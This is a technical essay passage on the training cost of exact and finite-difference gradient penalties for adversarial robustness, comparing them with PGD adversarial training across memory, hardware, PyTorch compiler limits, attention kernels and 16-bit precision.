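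For example, if there are two classes and their logits have input gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4), the true value is 9 + 16 = 25. If v selects the first logit, the estimate is 2 × 9 = 18, and if it selects the second, the estimate is 2 × 16 = 32. Other choices of v give values in between, and the average over all directions is 25. The factor of 2 in these estimates is C, the number of classes. The paper's formula for the estimate omits C, but the published algorithm includes it. Without it, the penalty on ImageNet would be a thousand times too weak.

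A single random vector gives a poor estimate of the penalty for a single image. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value, so the typical error can be up to 122% for ten classes (C = 10). But training averages the penalty over a batch, and the errors for different images are independent. With 100 images whose Jacobians are about equally large, the typical error of the average is at most about 12%. In their MNIST test with batches of 100, networks trained with one random vector per image had almost the same accuracy and Jacobian size as networks trained with the exact penalty.

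Hoffman and colleagues found that with one random vector, training a small MNIST network took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The largest factor they observed was about 2, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Counting multiplications also gives a factor of 2, because the method is double backpropagation applied to a random combination of the logits instead of the loss. They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet this way, which would have been impractical with a thousand backward passes per step.

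### Memory

Ordinary training stores the output of every layer during the forward pass, because the backward pass needs them to compute the weight derivatives. The backward pass also computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each layer's output. Ordinary training can discard each of these derivatives as soon as it has computed the next one from it.

Double backpropagation has to keep the intermediate values from the first backward pass in memory. In the two-weight example, the derivative of the penalty with respect to w₁ contains δ, so δ must still be stored when the second differentiation reaches w₁. A deep network has such a value for every output of every layer, so the number of stored intermediate values roughly doubles, though the exact factor depends on the architecture and on how the software handles each operation. The memory for the weights and the optimiser state does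 not change.

Memory use, like computation, is a multiple of what ordinary training needs, and the multiple does not increase as networks grow. But a graphics processor has a fixed amount of memory, and training fails if the values do not fit. For example, if ordinary training on a 32 GB processor uses 4 GB for the weights and optimiser and 20 GB for the intermediate values of 64 images, double backpropagation would need about 44 GB in total. Processing 32 images at a time brings the total back to 24 GB, and adding the weight derivatives from two half-batches gives the same update as before, provided the network does not use batch normalisation. A shortage of memory therefore usually makes training slower, and makes it impossible only when a single image no longer fits.

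Adversarial training needs hardly more memory than ordinary training, even with 30 PGD steps, because each step can discard its intermediate values before the next one begins. A longer attack adds training time, while the gradient penalty adds both time and memory.

Finite differences do not avoid this. The penalty compares the losses at x and z, and the obvious way to differentiate it is to store the intermediate values for both points, which again doubles them. A slower version can process the points one after the other. Write q for the difference quotient of one image and ∇ for the derivative with respect to the weights. The weight derivative of ℓ(x) + λq² is

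(1 − 2λq/h) ∇ℓ(x) + (2λq/h) ∇ℓ(z).

Once the software has computed q, both coefficients are plain numbers, so it can run backpropagation at x, discard the stored values and then run it at z. This takes one more forward pass.

Liu and colleagues ran into the memory problem when they used finite differences to estimate the gradient norm. They trained four image-quality networks on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, and had to adjust the batch sizes to avoid running out. The final batches contained between 1 and 16 images, with the batch of one used for a vision transformer. They do not report memory use with and without the penalty, so the size of the problem is unknown.

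They had chosen finite differences because they considered double backpropagation too slow and unsuitable for large networks, citing Finlay and Oberman. But Finlay and Oberman's evidence was about speed, and they published no memory measurements. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used eight V100s to train a Swin-B on full-size ImageNet images with exact double backpropagation, so memory did not rule out the method for a network of that size.

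## Has modern hardware removed the cost objection?

For image classifiers with around 100 million weights, modern hardware has mostly removed the objection. Training a Swin-B with an exact gradient penalty should take a little over a day on eight recent Nvidia processors. But faster hardware also speeds up adversarial training, which weakens the main reason for choosing the penalty. For much larger transformers, software is a further obstacle, because some of the PyTorch code that speeds up their training cannot compute the second derivatives that double backpropagation needs.

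### The hardware reply

Those who argue that modern hardware has removed the cost objection accept that a gradient penalty multiplies the cost of training but deny that this matters. An exact penalty makes training take about 2.5 times as long, and this factor does not grow with the size of the network. If the price of computation falls tenfold, training with the penalty costs a quarter of what training without a defence used to cost.

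The factor also applies only while the penalty is in use. Suppose ordinary training takes 300 epochs, and training with the penalty takes another 100, starting from the trained weights. If each update takes two network passes without the penalty and five with it, the two stages together take 1.8 times as much computation as ordinary training alone. Using the penalty for all 300 epochs would take 2.5 times as much. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from trained weights for this reason.

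The other half of the reply is that second derivatives have become routine. Finlay and Oberman note that researchers had already used gradient penalties to stabilise generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and to train autoencoders, which learn compact descriptions of data. In ordinary PyTorch, differentiating twice takes two short commands. When Qinyu asked on PyTorch's forum when version 2.0 would support it (*Double backward in torch2.0?*), another user differentiated t³ twice at t = 1 and got the correct values, 3 and 6. But Qinyu had meant PyTorch's optional compiler, torch.compile, which did not support it.

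### What the training runs cost

Training time in hours depends heavily on how many processors a team has. Finlay and Oberman adapted their ImageNet code from *ImageNet in 18 minutes*, an entry in the DAWNBench fast-training contest, but ordinary training took them 20.3 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Processor-hours (the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run) are a better measure of the computation required.

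The Swin-B rows below are estimates. Each is the measured time per batch multiplied by the number of batches in 100 epochs, assuming 1.28 million images in batches of 512.

| ImageNet training | Processors | Hours | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary (2019) | 4 consumer cards | 20 | 81 |
| ResNet-50, finite-difference penalty, λ = 1 (2019) | 4 consumer cards | 34 | 135 |
| Swin-B, ordinary (2024) | 8 V100s | 52 | 420 |
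| Swin-B, exact penalty (2024) | 8 V100s | 128 | 1,030 |
| Swin-B, PGD-3 (2024) | 8 V100s | 205 | 1,640 |

The estimates are 5.3 days for the penalty and 8.5 days for PGD-3. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give a rough figure of one week per run, which is between the two.

The 2024 penalised run used nearly eight times as many processor-hours as the 2019 one, even though it started from trained weights. A Swin-B has more than three times as many weights as a ResNet-50, so part of the increase comes from the larger network. Better hardware does not reduce the processor-hours needed for robust training if researchers use it to train larger models.

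Computing demands still limited what Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could test. They compared activation functions on a ResNet-50 because transformers took too much computation. To compare penalty strengths on the Swin-B, they trained an already penalised network for 30 more epochs instead of training from scratch for each strength. A team with enough computing power for one run may not have enough for the dozens it needs to tune a method.

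### What newer processors change

These are approximate peak speeds from Nvidia's published specifications, in trillions of operations per second. The 16-bit speeds are for the chips' matrix units and exclude any speedup from skipping zeros.

| Processor | Launched | 32-bit speed | 16-bit speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | 11 | no matrix units | 11 GB |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | 16 or 32 GB |
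| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 80 GB |
| B200 | 2024 | 75 | 2,250 | 180 GB |

If a B200 reaches the same share of its 32-bit peak as a V100, the penalised Swin-B run needs about 215 processor-hours, or 27 hours on eight processors. It could take less time, since newer chips can speed up 32-bit code by rounding numbers before multiplying them. A university laboratory could carry out a run of this size. The B200's additional memory also helps, because double backpropagation roughly doubles the intermediate values that training must store.

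Most of the recent progress, however, has been in low-precision arithmetic. From the V100 to the B200, peak 32-bit throughput rose about fivefold and peak 16-bit throughput eighteenfold. From the H100 to the B200, peak 32-bit throughput hardly changed. How much new hardware speeds up the penalty therefore depends on whether the penalty works in 16-bit arithmetic, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran their timings in 32-bit.

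### Adversarial training becomes cheaper too

Faster processors speed up both attack steps and gradient penalties. If both methods gain equally, PGD-3 still takes about 1.6 times as long as the penalty, but the difference in cost shrinks. The penalty saves about 610 processor-hours per Swin-B run on V100s and, by the same 32-bit estimate, about 130 on B200s. At an assumed price of $5 per processor-hour, PGD-3 costs around $640 more per run on B200s and gives 4.5 points more robust accuracy at 4/255. Most teams that need a robust classifier would pay the extra.

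Modern hardware therefore removes the objection that the penalty requires too much computation, but it also weakens the case for the penalty. The penalty's advantage over multi-step adversarial training is that it requires less computation, and this matters less as hardware gets faster.

The penalty's advantage over PGD-3 also shrinks when both methods start from trained weights. With 300 epochs of ordinary training followed by 100 of robust training, the total is 1,100 units for the penalty and 1,400 for PGD-3, where a unit is one network pass per update for one epoch. The penalty saves 37.5% of the computation in the robust stage but 21% of the total.

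Better algorithms have also reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman wrote in 2019 that recent research might overcome the computational burden of adversarial training on ImageNet. They cited Shafahi and colleagues, whose "free" adversarial training uses the same backward pass to improve the attack and update the weights. Reducing an attack from 30 steps to three cuts network passes from 62 to eight, a larger saving than switching from PGD-3 to the gradient penalty.

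The difference in cost would still matter for very large models, even with cheap processors. If ordinary training cost $100 million, training with the penalty throughout would cost about $250 million and training with PGD-3 about $400 million. The penalty would save about $150 million compared with PGD-3, but the developer could instead use ordinary training and spend the extra $150 million on a larger model.

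### How large are the robust networks?

The largest network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with the penalty was the Swin-B, with about 88 million weights, while adversarial training has been applied to the Swin-L, with about 200 million. Their experiments do not show whether the penalty would gain as much from a larger network as adversarial training does.

The difference in data is greater. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's own training set. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report using synthetic images for their penalised CIFAR-10 network.

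More data might help the gradient penalty in particular, by narrowing the gap that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between gradient norms on training and test images. But no amount of data makes the gradient at a clean image predict the loss further from that image, so adversarial training might remain more effective at larger perturbation sizes.

### Why compiled code rejects a second derivative

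Much of the speed of modern training comes from software that reorganises a network's calculations. PyTorch's torch.compile, for example, records the operations in a function and generates faster code for them. Ordinary PyTorch builds the computation graph as the program runs, so double backpropagation can extend it. According to *torch.compile has different autograd semantics* (2025, last updated June 2026), the compiler instead traces the backward pass in advance, when it compiles the forward pass. Double backpropagation requires the derivative of that backward code, which the compiler would have to generate separately.

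Early versions of the compiler gave wrong second derivatives without warning. PyTorch's *Make aot_autograd explicitly error when double backward* records the change that made the compiler show an error message instead. The error message matters for a gradient penalty because training with the wrong derivative could still lower the loss and seem to work.

Switching the compiler off for the second derivative alone does not prevent the double backward error, as a user found in the forum thread *Torch.compile emits double backward error even when the corresponding function is disabled*. Another participant explained that a compiled forward pass becomes a single node in the graph, which lacks the detail that ordinary differentiation needs. PyTorch's developers had worked on supporting double differentiation but dropped it because it was difficult and not their highest priority. The thread is undated,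 so they may have resumed the work since.

Computing the input gradient inside the compiled function does not solve the problem either. According to the record of the error-message change, this interrupts compilation, so PyTorch runs the derivative as if it were outside the function. In another undated thread, *Does torch.compile support gradient operation in the model?*, a participant thought a newer version should accept such code, but added that the compiler works best with large, uninterrupted backward graphs.

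These limits are specific to PyTorch's compiler. JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, lets a program take the gradient of a gradient and compile the result. A team could switch to JAX, but it would have to rewrite its training code.

### What the penalty loses without the compiler

Without the compiler, training with the penalty doesn't get the savings available to other methods. PyTorch's *[Reland] aot autograd explicitly errors on double backward* includes a memory test on MobileViT-S, a small image classifier with attention layers. Compilation reduced training memory by 28%, from 12.30 GB to 8.81 GB. If nearly all of the 12.30 GB held intermediate values, double backpropagation would need almost 25 GB, or 2.8 times as much as compiled ordinary training.

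If compilation makes ordinary training 1.3 times as fast but does not work with the penalty, training with the penalty goes from taking 2.5 times as long as ordinary training to 3.25 times as long. Adversarial training needs only first derivatives, so it can use the compiler.

If compilation made PGD-3 1.6 times faster, the exact penalty would lose its speed advantage, because PGD-3's eight compiled passes would take as long as the penalty's five uncompiled ones. PGD-2 needs only six passes, so a speed-up of 1.2 would be enough. Newer software could therefore make the exact penalty slower relative to adversarial training, even as both get faster.

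The finite-difference penalty avoids this problem. It uses only first derivatives, so a compiler can handle it like ordinary training. On current software, it may again be the more practical choice.

### Second derivatives through attention

Attention layers raise a related problem. A transformer divides its input into N tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), and an attention layer compares every token with every other, producing an N × N table of scores. A simple implementation stores the whole table, but flash attention computes it in small blocks, discards each block after use and recomputes it in the backward pass. It does this with a fused kernel, which is hand-written code that combines several operations. PyTorch can differentiate such a kernel only if a programmer has supplied its derivative.

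In the forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user tried to compute second derivatives of a GPT model and found that PyTorch had no derivative for flash attention's backward kernel, so the kernel allowed ordinary training but not double differentiation. Another participant avoided the same error by writing attention as separate matrix multiplications and a softmax (the function that turns scores into weights), which PyTorch can differentiate repeatedly.

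Upgrading PyTorch can cause the problem in code that used to work. The user who posted *2nd derivative for attn is not working* was training a transformer with a loss that included the model's derivative, as a gradient penalty does. The code ran in PyTorch 1.13.0 but failed in 2.1.0 with an error from another fused kernel, probably because the newer version selected that kernel automatically.

Going back to simple attention takes little extra memory for an image classifier such as Swin-B. Swin-B compares patches only within 7 × 7 windows, so each attention table has 49 × 49 = 2,401 entries. In a language model that processes 8,192 tokens at once, each table has about 67 million entries. With 32 tables in each of 32 layers and two bytes per entry, storing them takes about 137 GB for a single text. That would fill most of a B200's memory before double backpropagation stored any extra values.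 The successful Swin-B run is therefore weak evidence that the exact penalty would be practical for a large language model.

A kernel that supports second derivatives can avoid storing the tables. Morehead (2025), in *JVP Flash Attention*, released a beta version of one and compared it with PyTorch's simple attention in 16-bit arithmetic. At 128 tokens with no mask, the kernel used 4.14 MB and took 0.459 milliseconds, while PyTorch's attention used 16.51 MB and took 0.610 milliseconds. The memory saving grew from threefold at 32 tokens to fourfold at 128.

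The kernel does not support attention dropout, a common technique that randomly ignores some connections during training. It also failed some accuracy checks with an additive mask, a table of numbers added to the attention scores. The largest error was 18.3 at 32 tokens and 2.23 at 64, although the kernel passed at 128. Without a mask, the errors were about 0.002 or less. The failures matter for a Swin Transformer, which adds a table of position-dependent numbers to its scores and uses windows of 49 tokens.

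Standard kernels keep getting faster. PyTorch's *FlexAttention FlashAttention 4* reports that a new version runs 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the previous one when arithmetic is the bottleneck. Attention is only part of a network, so training as a whole speeds up by less. But someone has to write and test second derivatives for each new kernel before the exact penalty can use it.

### Sixteen-bit arithmetic

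Finite differences avoid second derivatives but are sensitive to rounding. The most common 16-bit format for training, bfloat16, stores numbers between 0.5 and 1 at intervals of 1/256, or about one brightness level. Finlay and Oberman's step of 0.01 in Euclidean length changes each colour value of a 224 × 224 image by only about 0.000026, roughly 1/150 of that interval. Rounding the inputs would erase almost the entire change for these pixels, so the penalty would fail to measure the slope of the loss. An attack of 4/255 spans about four intervals, so rounding affects adversarial training much less.

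A longer step would not be lost to rounding, but it would estimate the gradient less accurately. In the image-quality tests of Liu and colleagues, the smallest step, 0.001 per colour value, gave the best protection, but bfloat16 would mostly round it away for pixels between 0.5 and 1. Keeping the inputs in 32-bit would not fully solve the problem, because the network's later layers would still round their outputs.

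The exact penalty doesn't rely on a small step that rounding could erase, but its gradients can be too small for float16, the other common 16-bit format. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found individual gradient values as small as about 10⁻⁹ in the penalised Swin-B, and float16 rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. Values this small add little to the gradient's norm, but rounding also affects the intermediate results of both differentiations.

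The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large constant before backpropagation and divide the weight derivatives by it afterwards. With a gradient penalty, the program must also divide the input gradient by the constant before taking its norm, or the penalty will be too strong by that factor. Compiled code also needs care, because torch.compile assumes by default that the backward pass uses the same precision settings as the forward pass. According to PyTorch, if that assumption is wrong, the results can be incorrect without an error message. These problems are manageable, but a speed-up measured for ordinary 16-bit training may not carry over to training with the penalty.

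### Text and multimodal models

Language models pose a problem that faster hardware cannot solve. Their input consists of discrete tokens, so the loss has no derivative with respect to it. A gradient penalty can instead use the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model converts tokens into. But an attacker who controls only the text has to replace whole tokens and cannot make arbitrarily small changes to an embedding.

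Replacing a token can change its embedding greatly. If the old and new embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, the distance between them is 141% of that length. An attack of 4/255 changes a colour value of 0.5 by about 3%. The gradient at the original embedding would have to predict the loss across a far larger relative change than in the image experiments, so those experiments are weak evidence of how well a penalty would protect against changes of wording.

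The penalty fits more naturally on the image input of a multimodal model, because pixels can change by small amounts and an attack size of 4/255 means the same as it does for an image classifier. Training still requires differentiating twice through attention over all the image and text tokens, so memory and fused kernels are again a problem for long inputs.
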